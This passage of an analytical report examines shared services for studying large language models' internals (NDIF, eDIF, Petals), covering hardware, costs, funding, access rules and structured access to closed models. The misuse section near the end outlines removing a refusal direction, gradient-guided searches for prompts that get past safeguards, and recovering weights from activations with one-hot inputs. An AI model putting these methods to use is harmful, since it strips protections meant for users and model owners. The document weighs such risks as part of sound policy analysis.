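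Users sent few requests in mid-May, but more than 700 on the busiest day in late June, or about one every two minutes. If each had been a two-second patch, 700 requests would have kept a model busy for 23 minutes. Total computation was therefore probably not the main problem. But because the server ran jobs in the order they arrived, a burst of requests or a few long jobs could still have caused delays.

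Most requests succeeded, but models sometimes froze, and models split over several GPUs occasionally crashed when an experiment accessed their parameters. Downloading activations took up to 30 minutes. At an assumed 100 Mbit/s, a 30-minute download would transfer 22.5 GB, which is every hidden state of an 8B Llama model for about 86,000 tokens, so a fairly modest dataset could have caused these delays. Users asked for automatic retries and a way to switch models during a session.

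Users who gave feedback rated the framework 4.0 on average for intuitiveness and 4.2 for onboarding and ease of use, on a scale of 1 to 5. Heithoff and colleagues report that 83.3% had partly integrated the service into their research and that all of them wanted to keep using it.

Heithoff and colleagues acknowledge that participation was low but don't say how many users responded. These figures, like the users' estimates of time saved, are consistent with only six respondents. Five out of six is 83.3%, and six ratings that add up to 25 average about 4.2. If there were only six, ten of the sixteen users gave no feedback, and they may have been less satisfied or may hardly have used the service.

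The researchers' choice of models is more informative than their ratings. They mainly used GPT-2 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and only occasionally the 70B model from the same series. GPT-2 runs on a laptop, and a single gaming GPU with 24 GB can hold an 8B model. Some users may have been testing their code on a small model first, as NNsight encourages, and the crashes may have discouraged others from using the large one. Still, the pilot is better evidence that a small team can install and run NDIF's software than that the researchers needed a shared service for large models.

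The Ansbach server stayed open to selected pilot users after the study, and the team was negotiating for access to an H200 cluster through Heilbronn University.

### Memory that no other model can use

The three main models on the Ansbach server took up all eight GPUs but less than half of the memory. At 16 bits per parameter, the allocation was:

| Model | GPUs | Memory | Weights | Share used by weights |
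|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1 | 48 GB | 0.25 GB | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 2 | 96 GB | 16 GB | 17% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 5 | 240 GB | 141 GB | 59% |
| Total | 8 | 384 GB | 157 GB | 41% |

eDIF's set-up gave each GPU to a single model, so the 99 GB left over on the 70B model's five GPUs could not be used for anything else. This is often called stranded memory. It would have been enough for the weights of six more 8B models.

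Not all of the spare memory was wasted, because experiments need room for activations, and a backward pass needs a lot of it. Three A6000s could have held the 70B model's weights, but with only 3 GB to spare. Four would have left 51 GB, which may or may not have been enough for what the users wanted to do. The team had no tool to predict this, so it set the GPU counts by trial and error. The waste is clearer for GPT-2, since almost any experiment on it would have fitted in a fraction of its GPU.

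Small models waste more memory on larger GPUs. An 8B model alone on an H200 would leave 125 GB unused, compared with 32 GB on an A40. NDIF's mix of the two therefore makes sense, because small models can run on the A40s, leaving the H200 machine free for models that need it.

### Why batch clusters suit a permanent service badly

Most academic supercomputers run batch jobs. A researcher requests some GPUs for a fixed time, the scheduler starts the job when enough GPUs are free, and the job stops when the time is up. This works well for a simulation that runs overnight, but less well for a model that should be available at any moment, because the job serving it has no natural end.

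Delta limits its ordinary H200 jobs to 48 hours. According to ACCESS's *Delta GPU*, jobs in that queue waited 4.8 hours on average in the 30 days to 26 October 2026, and up to 74.3 hours. Suppose a service ran as an ordinary job and joined the queue again each time it stopped. With average waits, it would be available for

48 ÷ (48 + 4.8) ≈ 91% of the time,

and one bad wait would take it offline for three days. The real figures would probably be worse, because the average includes jobs that need one or two GPUs and can start sooner than a job that needs all eight. The operator could queue the next job early so that the two overlap, but would then sometimes occupy two of Delta's eight H200 machines and would still have to load every model again.

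Charging is another difficulty. On DeltaAI, ACCESS charges for the GPUs a job reserves, whether or not it uses them. Keeping Llama 3.1 405B on three DeltaAI machines for a year would cost

12 GPUs × 8,760 hours ≈ 105,000 GPU-hours,

even if nobody ran an experiment.

The eDIF team ran into software problems when they tried to install NDIF at Friedrich-Alexander University, which lent them a machine with eight AMD MI300X GPUs. Docker relies on root access, the right to change anything on a machine, and the operators of a shared cluster can't give that to users. The team had to switch to Apptainer, a container system that works without root access but lacks several of Docker's features. They rewrote scripts, networking and the services' startup code, but got only the core parts running and didn't attempt a full deployment.

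Switching from Nvidia to AMD hardware was easier because PyTorch hides most of the differences. The MI300X machine had 1,536 GB of memory, four times as much as the Ansbach server. The team used this university's hardware to test Llama 4 Maverick, a much larger model than any they hosted on their own hardware.

A cluster's operator can remove these obstacles by setting machines aside for a service. NDIF presumably has such an arrangement on Delta, since it offers continuous access. Gaulin describes another precedent in *Argonne National Laboratory Launches Large-Scale AI Inference Service for Open Science*: the US laboratory now runs language models for researchers directly on its supercomputers. The article describes access to the models' answers rather than their activations, but the operator still has to keep a model available.

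For short experiments, the batch queue can also be a reasonable alternative to NDIF. Delta has an interactive H200 queue with a one-hour limit per job, and the average wait there was about 18 minutes. A researcher who already has an allocation could load Llama 3.1 405B in four or five minutes and use the rest of the hour without competing with other users. However, they would have to do their own engineering, and a request for all eight GPUs may take longer than average to start.

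### What a trillion parameters need

The weights of a trillion-parameter model take up 2 TB at 16 bits per parameter and 1 TB at 8 bits. The table lists the minimum hardware that can hold them.

| Precision | Weights | 80 GB GPUs | H200s | DeltaAI machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 2 TB | 25 | 15 | 6 |
| 8 bits | 1 TB | 13 | 8 | 3 |
| 4 bits | 0.5 TB | 7 | 4 | 2 |

NDIF's H200 machine could therefore hold such a model at 8 bits, if nothing else used its GPUs. That would leave 128 GB for experiments, or 16 GB per GPU, whereas Llama 3.1 405B at 16 bits leaves 40 GB per GPU. Forward passes on short prompts would fit easily, but experiments that use long texts, run backward passes or save many activations could run out of memory.

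At 16 bits, the model would need two H200 machines. NDIF had one in June 2026, and Delta has eight. Researchers couldn't run the model themselves through Delta's ordinary H200 queue either, because ACCESS lists a maximum of one machine per job. DeltaAI lets a job span several machines, so six of its 152 would be enough.

Most models of this size are mixture-of-experts models. A layer has many small blocks of neurons, called experts, instead of one large block, and a small network called a router picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for any one token. The other 634 billion still have to be in memory because the next token may use them.

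This changes the balance between memory and computation. For a dense model, which uses all N of its parameters for every token, a forward pass takes about

2N operations per token,

one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. A backward pass that calculates gradients for activations takes about another 2N, because it sends the gradient back through each matrix once. The total is then about 4N, twice the cost of the forward pass. Training the model's own parameters would add another 2N, but the interpretability methods described here leave those parameters alone.

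For a mixture-of-experts model, N is roughly the number of active parameters. That gives the following costs per token, in billions of operations:

| Model | Parameters in memory | Forward pass | With gradients for activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 810 | 1,620 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 74 | 148 |
| A dense model with a trillion parameters | 1 trillion | 2,000 | 4,000 |

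Holding a large model's weights in memory is harder than doing its arithmetic. R1 has 1.7 times as many parameters as Llama 3.1 405B but needs about an eleventh of the arithmetic. Even for the dense model, forward passes on 1,000 prompts of 100 tokens each would take only 2 × 10¹⁷ operations. Thirty-two H100s running at a third of their peak speed would finish in about 19 seconds, or 38 with gradients.

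Mixture-of-experts models are well suited to sharing because they need a lot of expensive memory but do little arithmetic per token. A group with its own copy would leave most of its GPUs' computing power idle. Many users could share one copy before using up that power, especially if NDIF combined their prompts in a single forward pass.

The saving in arithmetic doesn't always make a pass faster, because the GPUs also have to read the experts' weights from memory. Each of R1's mixture-of-experts layers picks 8 of 256 experts for each token. If the choices were random, a ten-token prompt would use about 70 different experts in a layer, and a batch of 100 tokens would use about 245. For the larger batch, the GPUs would read nearly all the weights, as they would for a dense model.

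Downloads, on the other hand, get smaller. R1 has 61 layers, and its hidden states have 7,168 numbers each, so one token's hidden states take

61 × 7,168 × 2 bytes ≈ 0.87 MB,

compared with 4.1 MB for Llama 3.1 405B. Saving every layer for 100,000 tokens gives 87 GB instead of 413 GB, and the download takes 24 minutes instead of almost two hours at 60 MB per second. Mixture-of-experts models get most of their parameters from the number of experts, and adding experts doesn't make the hidden states any wider.

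### Which of the largest open models researchers can share

Researchers have studied the internals of open-weight models with a trillion parameters, but they ran the models themselves instead of using a shared service. Goodfire worked with Kimi K2 Thinking, and the UK AI Security Institute tested vLLM-Lens on Kimi K2.5. The institute's sixteen H100s would have had 1,280 GB of memory at 80 GB each. A trillion parameters take about 2,000 GB at 16 bits each, so the institute can't have used 16-bit weights.

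Neither model is on NDIF's lists from April and June 2026. eDIF's largest regular model had 70 billion parameters, and the largest in the Petals documentation is Llama 3.1 405B, so DeepSeek R1, on NDIF, is the largest model that any of these services is known to have offered with access to its internals. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, about 17 months before the June list. The Llama 3.1 models were almost two years old by then.

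NDIF's builders had larger models in mind early on. A diagram in Bau Lab's *NDIF resilient ecosystem* shows several users' experiments running on a "Huge Model, 1T params". The H200 machine could hold such a model at 8 bits, so memory alone doesn't explain why the lists stop short of that size. Someone also has to adapt NDIF's model-splitting code to each new architecture and test that interventions still work correctly. NDIF may also have chosen to keep older models because published studies used them and other groups want to reproduce the results.

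Older models are still useful for studying mechanisms that carry over to newer ones. But if an ability appears only in the newest models, researchers who depend on shared services can't study it until a service hosts one of those models.

### Lower precision

The most practical way to run a trillion-parameter model on NDIF's current hardware is to round its parameters to 8 bits or fewer, but findings from the rounded model may not hold for the original.

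DeepSeek released R1's weights at 8 bits, so a service that hosts them in that form is hosting the original. For a model released at 16 bits, rounding to 8 changes nearly every weight slightly. If the weights in a group lie between −1 and 1 and the format has 256 evenly spaced values, those values are about 0.008 apart, so no weight moves by more than 0.004. That is negligible for a weight of 0.9 but 20% of a weight of 0.02. A neuron multiplies thousands of inputs by their weights and adds the results, and the errors partly cancel, which helps explain why benchmark scores hardly change.

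An activation patch on the rounded model is still a valid experiment on that model, because every run uses the same weights. If the patch turns "Paris" into "Rome" by a wide margin, the 16-bit model would very likely behave the same way. Prakash and colleagues found the same belief-tracking mechanism in the 8-bit version of Llama 3.1 405B as in smaller models, which is mildly reassuring, but they didn't compare two precisions of the same model.

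Rounding is more likely to mislead in these cases:

- **Small effects.** An experiment that ranks thousands of neurons by tiny changes in the output may rank them in a different order.
- **Close choices between experts.** If a router scores two experts almost equally, a small error can send the token to the other one, and the hidden state then changes by much more than the rounding did.
- **Tools made for another precision.** A probe or sparse autoencoder trained on 16-bit activations may be less accurate on activations from the rounded model.
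- **Gradients.** Some software for low-precision models supports only the forward pass.

Heithoff and colleagues plan to study how rounding and splitting a model affect activation analysis, probing and causal tracing, but had not done so when they described the pilot. A basic test would need only two H200s, which can hold Llama 3.1 70B at both 16 bits (141 GB) and 8 bits (about 71 GB). A team could run the same few thousand patches on each version and see how often the top results differ. Until such a comparison is published, researchers who use an 8-bit model should repeat their main result on a smaller model at both precisions.

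### Swapping models and reserving hours

Swapping lets one set of GPUs serve several large models in turn. It works best when swaps are infrequent. If loading takes four minutes and each model then stays for an hour, the GPUs are available for 60 of every 64 minutes, or 94% of the time. But if two users take turns sending two-second patches to different models, the GPUs spend more than 99% of their time loading.

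An operator can avoid this by keeping each model loaded for a minimum time, but people who want another model then wait longer. Keeping the weights in ordinary memory makes the swap faster. That works for NDIF's two warm models, but a trillion-parameter model at 16 bits would take up 2,000 of the H200 machine's 2,048 GB of ordinary memory, leaving no room for a second model. Loading it from disk would take roughly nine to thirteen minutes at the 2.7 to 3.5 GB per second estimated earlier.

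Reserved hours make waits predictable. NDIF might load a trillion-parameter model for 20 hours a week, about 12% of the time, and announce the hours in advance. Researchers could prepare their code on a small model and queue their jobs for those hours. NNsight already lets them submit a job and collect the result later. The server software has a scheduling function, and the eDIF team was considering time slots and GPU quotas for each user.

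Reserved hours suit a sweep of patches that a researcher has planned in detail. Exploratory work would suffer more, because each experiment depends on the last result and the next slot may be days away. Losing a whole slot to a bug would also be frustrating. Even so, combining reserved hours with 8-bit weights is the cheapest way to offer a trillion-parameter model, since it needs no new GPUs.

### More sites

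Another service like eDIF shortens queues but doesn't automatically allow larger models. The Ansbach server's 384 GB can't hold Llama 3.1 405B even at 8 bits, and ten such servers in ten cities would each be limited to the same small models. A single machine with eight H200s would do more to allow larger models than several of these servers. If the negotiations with Heilbronn succeed, eDIF's capacity could come close to NDIF's.

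Sites would be more useful together if they specialised. One could keep Llama 3.1 405B loaded and another R1, so neither would have to swap models. Researchers could easily switch between sites, because NNsight takes the server's address from a single setting. NDIF has also made new sites easier to set up by offering its server as a ready-made Docker image, which was available by November 2026. eDIF didn't have that image when it worked from the code on GitHub. Each site would still need people to maintain it and, in most cases, a grant to pay for the GPUs.

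AMD's hardware could make hosting trillion-parameter models cheaper. A machine like the one at Friedrich-Alexander University would hold a trillion parameters at 8 bits with 536 GB left for experiments, over four times as much as NDIF's H200 machine would have left. Heithoff and colleagues consider AMD's prices competitive, but their test was too small to show whether NDIF would run reliably on such a machine for months.

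### Swarms

A swarm looks like the natural way to pool memory, but mixture-of-experts models suit volunteers' machines badly. A Petals server has to hold at least one complete layer. At 8 bits, a layer of Llama 3.1 405B takes about 3.2 GB. A trillion-parameter model with R1's 61 layers would need

1,000 GB ÷ 61 ≈ 16 GB per layer,

so an 8 GB gaming GPU couldn't hold even one. A 24 GB card could hold exactly one, and the swarm would need at least 61 of them. With 50 milliseconds for each trip between machines, every generated token would take about three seconds before any computation.

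Reliability is a bigger problem. If each of the 61 machines were online 95% of the time, all of them would be online together only

0.95⁶¹ ≈ 4% of the time.

The model would be complete about 86% of the time with two machines per layer and about 99% of the time with three. Three machines per layer would require 183 volunteers with expensive cards to run a single model.

A private swarm run by institutions is more realistic. Three servers like the one in Ansbach have 1,152 GB together, enough for the weights of a trillion-parameter model at 8 bits, and a token would pass through three sites instead of 61. The institutions would have to keep all three running, and researchers could access only the hidden states between layers. The institutions would also need new software, or someone willing to add support for these models to Petals, whose code has not changed since September 2024.

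## Funding, access rules and control

NDIF is free for researchers, so its future depends on whoever pays for its staff and GPUs. Most of the money comes from a single grant, which NSF announced as $9 million to Northeastern University.

The award, number IIS-2408455, is a cooperative agreement, a form of grant in which the agency stays involved in the work. It runs from 1 May 2024 to 30 April 2028, according to HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*, which republishes federal award data. By August 2025, about a third of the way through the award, NSF had committed $6,191,643, or 69% of the announced total. The record doesn't mention a renewal.

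Spread over four years, $9 million is $2.25 million a year. The grant plans no payments to partner institutions, so the GPUs at NCSA, the Illinois supercomputing centre, presumably come out of separate NSF funding. NSF has, for example, given the centre a further $9.8 million for its two clusters, according to NCSA's *NSF Awards Additional $9.8 Million for Delta, DeltaAI*, which also mentions NDIF. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, renting eight H200s for a year would cost

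8 × 8,760 hours × $3 ≈ $210,000,

or less than a tenth of NDIF's yearly budget. A second H200 machine, which would let NDIF host a trillion-parameter model at 16 bits, would therefore be a modest addition. The engineers' time may be harder to find. On its team page, NDIF lists David Bau as director, four other Northeastern professors, three software engineers and an outreach manager. Three engineers is a small number for a library, a server and a public service.

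An eleven-member external advisory board advises on strategy and on what researchers need. All the members work at universities or university computing centres, and one is an assistant director at NCSA.

Other donors have mainly supported individuals. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues thank Open Philanthropy for supporting six of their paper's twenty authors, and Manifund and the Zuckerman fellowship for supporting one each. Grants like these help researchers develop new methods, but they wouldn't keep a public service running after April 2028.

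### NSF's budget and the national AI resource

Widder (2026), in *IMHO*, calculates that NSF's research account was $7,176.5 million in both fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2026, but that its six older directorates together lost $860 million, or 16%. Computing, the field under which NSF lists NDIF's award, is one of the six. Congress had limited any cut to 5% of the 2024 level, and Widder finds that all six directorates were cut by more than that.

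NSF also held back money that Congress had approved. UA.News' *Lofgren questions NSF over $1.4 billion for research* puts the undistributed amount at 20% of the 2026 research budget, citing reports from The Hill and the New York Times. Two unnamed sources told the Times that the administration wanted to spend it on other priorities, including AI and quantum computing. That could help NDIF, although the report does not link the money to it.

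In late November 2026, the 2027 budget was still undecided, and a temporary law was funding agencies until 11 December. McKenzie (2026) reports in *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* that the Senate, unlike the House, proposed a modest increase for NSF. The Stand Up for Science Foundation warned in *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* that both the amounts and the rules protecting them remained unsettled.

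NDIF's immediate funding risk is limited to the $2.8 million that NSF had not committed as of August 2025, and NSF may have committed some of it since. The larger risk is that no new grant replaces the current one when it ends in 2028. NDIF's focus on AI should help it get further funding, because the government wants to spend more on AI, but it would still have to compete with projects expected to bring faster economic returns.

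Hardware could come from the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), an NSF-led programme that gives researchers access to computers, models and data. It began as a two-year pilot in January 2024, and Government Executive (2026) reports that it is becoming permanent. NSF lists advancing "AI interpretability, security and trust" among the programme's goals and names NDIF among the projects that use NAIRR resources.

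In September 2026, NSF announced a NAIRR operations centre led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center. GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* lists the award at up to $35 million. The centre will coordinate the organisations that supply resources, run a national portal and train users. Its listed duties do not include buying GPUs for a service like NDIF, so NDIF would still depend on what partners and supercomputing centres offer.

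During the pilot, Nvidia pledged $30 million in support, including $24 million of computing time, and another partner pledged a million GPU-hours, enough to run an eight-GPU machine for about 14 years. But pledges for research projects may come as short allocations, and NDIF needs GPUs that run continuously.

The DeltaAI cluster at NCSA could outlast NDIF's grant. ACCESS's *NCSA DeltaAI* lists it as in production until November 2029, 18 months after the grant ends. Without a renewal, there could be GPUs capable of running NDIF's models but nobody employed to maintain the service.

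### eDIF's funding

eDIF has hosts but no comparable grant. Heithoff and colleagues report that the participating institutions have confirmed long-term support for the infrastructure, and that Friedrich-Alexander University lent its machine without a formal agreement. Such goodwill suited a six-week pilot, but researchers planning a two-year project would want a firmer commitment.

When the team described the pilot, it had held early talks with possible funders. It specified only one grant application, for interfaces that let people run experiments without writing code. That grant might bring in more users without paying for the engineers and GPUs needed to serve them.

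### Who may use the services

NDIF's software is open to anyone, but NDIF limits its NSF-funded GPUs to educational and research users with "a U.S. affiliation or collaborator", according to its FAQ. These users create an account through CILogon, which lets people sign in with their university login, and receive the API key required for remote experiments.

A researcher in Nairobi can use NNsight on local hardware, but needs an American collaborator to use NDIF's copy of Llama 3.1 405B. The FAQ doesn't explain what counts as a collaborator or who checks. A university login isn't enough to confirm a joint project, because it only shows where somebody works.

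According to Granted AI's *NSF National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) for LLM Transparency Research*, a listing on a grant-search site, users must also accept a service agreement and briefly describe their plans, and graduate students need faculty support. These conditions are plausible for a federally funded service, but the listing is second-hand, so applicants should check them with NDIF.

Access to the largest model, Llama 3.1 405B, was narrower at first. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues thank the early testers of a pilot programme for it. NDIF's *Get Started* describes all the hosted Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek R1 models as "open for public use", which suggests that users no longer need separate approval from NDIF for the large ones. They may still need approval from the company that made the model.

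eDIF's pilot was more selective. Applicants needed a European affiliation and a focus on mechanistic interpretability, and the team chose 16 of the 29 for their expertise and their need for heavy computation. Experienced users make sense for testing unreliable software, but this excludes newcomers, whom a shared service could help most. Between the American and European rules, researchers in most of the world also have no service of their own. They can install NDIF's server, provided they have the GPUs.

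The operators choose which models to host. NDIF's advisory board can pass on what researchers want, and NDIF offers to load some models on request, but the Northeastern team presumably has the final say over which models run on the GPUs. The Ansbach team replaced models during the pilot as experiments required. Its users asked for small recent models such as Qwen and Gemma 3, and the team wants to add Salamander from Barcelona and Teuken from the German Fraunhofer institute, which are otherwise hard to access. Choosing models by size alone would therefore serve some researchers badly.

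### How Hugging Face enforces a licence

Some open-weight models come with conditions. Meta requires people to accept its licence before they download Llama, and Hugging Face gives out the files only to approved accounts. NDIF relies on this approval instead of running its own check. For Llama 3.1 405B, it works roughly like this:

1. The researcher signs in to Hugging Face, accepts Meta's terms and waits for approval.
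2. NNsight downloads the model's configuration with the researcher's Hugging Face credentials and builds the copy without weights.
3. The researcher writes the experiment against that copy and sends it to NDIF.

Without approval, the download in step 2 fails, so the researcher can't prepare the experiment in the usual way. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe the restriction as "naturally enforced".

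This arrangement is convenient because NDIF doesn't have to interpret licences or keep lists of approved people. It is also easy to get around, since the configuration is a small text file that an approved colleague could pass on. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues don't describe a separate check by NDIF's server. Without one, the system stops honest users who have skipped a step but not someone determined to avoid it. The harm is limited because that person still never receives the weights.

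NDIF's dependence on Hugging Face matters more now that Nvidia is buying Hugging Face. Nvidia confirmed the $12.93 billion purchase in September 2026 and promised to keep the site open, according to The Next Web. If it keeps that promise, NDIF's users should notice no difference. But Nvidia, the world's main seller of AI chips, would own the site used to control who can download a model's files, and a later owner or manager could change the terms.

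NDIF could keep running the models it has already downloaded if the site became unavailable. But new users couldn't get the configuration files they need, and NDIF would have trouble adding models. It could distribute the configuration files itself, but it would then need its own way to check licences. Keeping copies of the weights and agreeing on a fallback with the model makers would be sensible precautions.

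Nvidia's interests also differ from those of the services because it competes with AMD. eDIF plans to test AMD hardware, and Hugging Face hosts software and models that people run on both companies' chips. There is no evidence that Nvidia intends to disadvantage eDIF or Hugging Face, but a public research service would be safer if it could obtain models from more than one place.

### Petals has no one to admit or expel users

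The public Petals swarm has no application form, nationality rule or service agreement. Anyone can run a client, and anyone with a suitable GPU can run a server. The model makers' licences still apply, and clients have to download a model's embedding table from Hugging Face, which can refuse access to restricted models.

A client doesn't have to run a server, so researchers can use other people's GPUs without offering their own, which makes it hard to explain why anyone should contribute. Some volunteers may want to support open research or belong to a group that needs the same model. Others may enjoy helping, as people do when they donate computing time to other scientific projects. Borzunov and colleagues suggested rewarding servers with points that their owners could spend on faster service, but left this for future work.

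Points would deal with free riding only if the swarm could count contributions accurately, which is difficult when some servers may return false results. Points would also bring back some of the administration that a swarm avoids.

Responsibility is equally unclear. If a layer becomes unavailable just before a researcher's deadline, no operator is obliged to restore it. If a client uses the swarm to write threats, several volunteers will each have done part of the computation without knowing its purpose. Volunteers can shut down their own servers, but clients have no accounts that anyone could close. The client might be held legally responsible, or authorities in some places might question the volunteers, but identifying the client would take more work than looking up an API key.

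| | NDIF | eDIF pilot | Public Petals swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Mainly NSF | Host institutions | Volunteers |
| Who may use it | Researchers with a US affiliation or collaborator | 16 selected researchers in Europe | Anyone |
| Identification | Institutional login and API key | Access token | None |
| Who chooses the models | NDIF's team | eDIF's team | Volunteers, within what the software supports |
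| Who can stop an abusive user | NDIF | eDIF | Nobody for the whole swarm |

A private swarm avoids many of these problems because its members know one another and can agree on rules. It then needs an administrator, and in that respect it resembles a small NDIF.

### Quotas and personal data at eDIF

eDIF plans to add user roles and quotas to its access tokens as it grows. A role could, for example, let a student run experiments without letting them load a new model. A quota could cap the GPU time each person uses, so that one long training job doesn't delay everyone else.

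Heithoff and colleagues also intend to make all data handling and usage tracking comply with the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law. Broadly, the law requires an organisation that holds personal data to have a lawful purpose, keep only the data needed for that purpose and let people see what it holds about them. On eDIF, such data would include names, email addresses and logs that connect a token to its experiments. It could also include prompts, for example if a researcher tests how a model processes patients' letters.

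Quotas make it harder to limit what the service records about its users, because the operator can't enforce them without recording how much each person used. eDIF's monitoring software already stores logs and long-term usage figures. The team could keep each account's GPU-seconds for, say, a month and delete prompts as soon as each job ends. If several institutions share the service, they also need to agree on who answers users' requests for their data.

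A German hospital that sends letters containing patient data to NDIF needs a legal basis for transferring them to the United States. Letters sent to the European service in Ansbach stay in the EU, which gives that service a clear legal advantage. With either service, the hospital would also need permission to use the letters for this purpose, and made-up letters would often work just as well.

### Does access to internals help people misuse models?

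Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that the transparency they offer could help people abuse large models, for example by exploiting weaknesses. If a researcher finds a direction in the hidden states that is present when the model refuses a harmful request, subtracting it might make the model comply. Gradients could also guide an automated search for a prompt that gets past the model's safeguards, and that prompt might work on other models.

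The usual reply is that the weights are already public. Anyone can download Llama 3.1 405B, make the same change and keep the altered model, and NDIF doesn't distribute anything that Meta hasn't already released.

This reply is incomplete, because the case for NDIF depends on the claim that most people can't run such a model. If lack of hardware stops researchers from running these models, it should stop some attackers too, and free hardware would help both groups.

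The cost of hardware supports the case for the service, though, because it is a much higher barrier to sustained research than to a single harmful use. The 405B model's sixteen GPUs cost $48 an hour, so reserving them for a six-month research project costs about $210,000, which few university groups can pay. An attacker who needs them for only an afternoon pays about $200. NNsight does remove much of the engineering that would otherwise hinder an inexperienced attacker, but such a person could more easily misuse a smaller model on one rented GPU.

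An attacker would also have good reasons to avoid NDIF, because its login identifies users and its server receives their prompts and code in readable form. That deters people only if they expect NDIF to check what they submit, and NDIF doesn't appear to have published how it monitors for abuse. A short public policy on what it logs, what it forbids and when it suspends a key would make this deterrent more credible.

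NDIF probably adds little risk for the models it hosts today. Published results are a separate risk, because anyone who has the weights can use a paper that explains how to remove a safeguard, whether the research was done on NDIF or on the researchers' own GPUs. Petals has no accounts, so it protects less against direct misuse than NDIF does, but it also gives access to fewer internals.

### Offering the same access to closed models

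The makers of closed models keep the weights secret, so the argument that the weights are public doesn't apply to them. Researchers still want to study these models because they include many of the most capable ones. The proposed compromise is structured access, in which the company keeps the weights and lets outsiders perform defined operations on the running model.

Bau credits the proposal to Bucknall and Trager's *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023), which analyzes recent research methods. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues cite the same work to support the need for interfaces that reveal more than commercial ones do. The argument starts from the fact that methods such as patching and attribution need activations or gradients, but not a personal copy of the weights.

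Bau presents NDIF and NNsight as a "middle ground" between closed models and open weights. Researchers can study a hosted model in depth, and its owner can still withdraw it. If a model is closed, only the company can examine its internals, so society may be slow to notice or explain new problems. Releasing the weights can't be undone. Bau's example is Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose parameters Stability AI published. People used it to make sexual abuse images of children, and the company couldn't recall the copies.

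He expects companies to benefit too, because those that can inspect and customise a model may invest more in products built on it. He also hopes that many outside researchers, using one standard interface, would find problems that a fixed list of safety tests misses. In his plan, the NSF-funded service is a pilot for later commercial or regulatory versions.

Bau writes that one benefit of a shared service is that it could update models automatically when somebody discovers a new risk. But an update changes the weights, so a company would have to keep old versions available to at least some researchers for outsiders to be able to reproduce earlier results.

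Companies' most obvious fear is losing the weights. Besides the limit on outgoing data, Bau proposes contracts that forbid copying. The limit matters even if users can't open the weight files, because they could work out the weights from activations. A typical matrix inside a layer computes

y = Wx.

If a user can set the input x of a weight matrix W and read its output y, they can set one number in x to 1 and the rest to 0, which makes y one column of W. Repeating this for every position in x recovers the whole matrix. For one of the 1.7 GB matrices in Llama 3.1 405B, the outputs take up exactly as much space as the matrix. If the service limits its total output to 26 KB per second, the rate that would protect such a model for a year, copying one matrix would use the entire allowance for 19 hours. The data limit therefore works about as well against this attack as against direct copying.

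The limit works less well against imitation. A competitor could train its own model to reproduce a closed model's hidden states, and might need to download far less data than the full weights. Downloading a million hidden states from a model as wide as Llama 3.1 405B would take about two weeks under the limit. A company would want to watch for users who collect activations in bulk, though some of them would be training sparse autoencoders for legitimate research.

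NNsight would also reveal a closed model's design, because it builds its local copy from a configuration that gives the number of layers and the width of each, details that companies often keep secret. It also sends the researcher's Python code to the server, so the company would have to isolate outsiders' code from the model's weights. Misuse is a more serious concern with closed models too, because a method for switching off their safeguards would give users a capability they couldn't get by downloading the weights.

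Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say that companies could technically meet these requirements and encourage them to adopt the approach, but they demonstrate it only on open models. All the models NDIF listed in April and June 2026 had public weights. Companies' contributions to NAIRR resemble ordinary commercial access. Anthropic offered ten climate researchers API access to Claude, and OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for research on safety and social effects. Neither company mentioned activations or gradients in its pledge. A company might have given selected auditors deeper access under a private agreement, and outsiders would not necessarily know.

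A company could start by offering much less than NNsight does. For the Colosseum patch, its server would need only three commands: store a hidden state under a name, copy it into another run, and return the scores of two chosen words. Researchers would never receive the hidden state, its width or any weights, and the company wouldn't have to run anyone's code. Researchers couldn't use new methods that need other operations, but they could test whether a mechanism they found in an open model also exists in a closed one.
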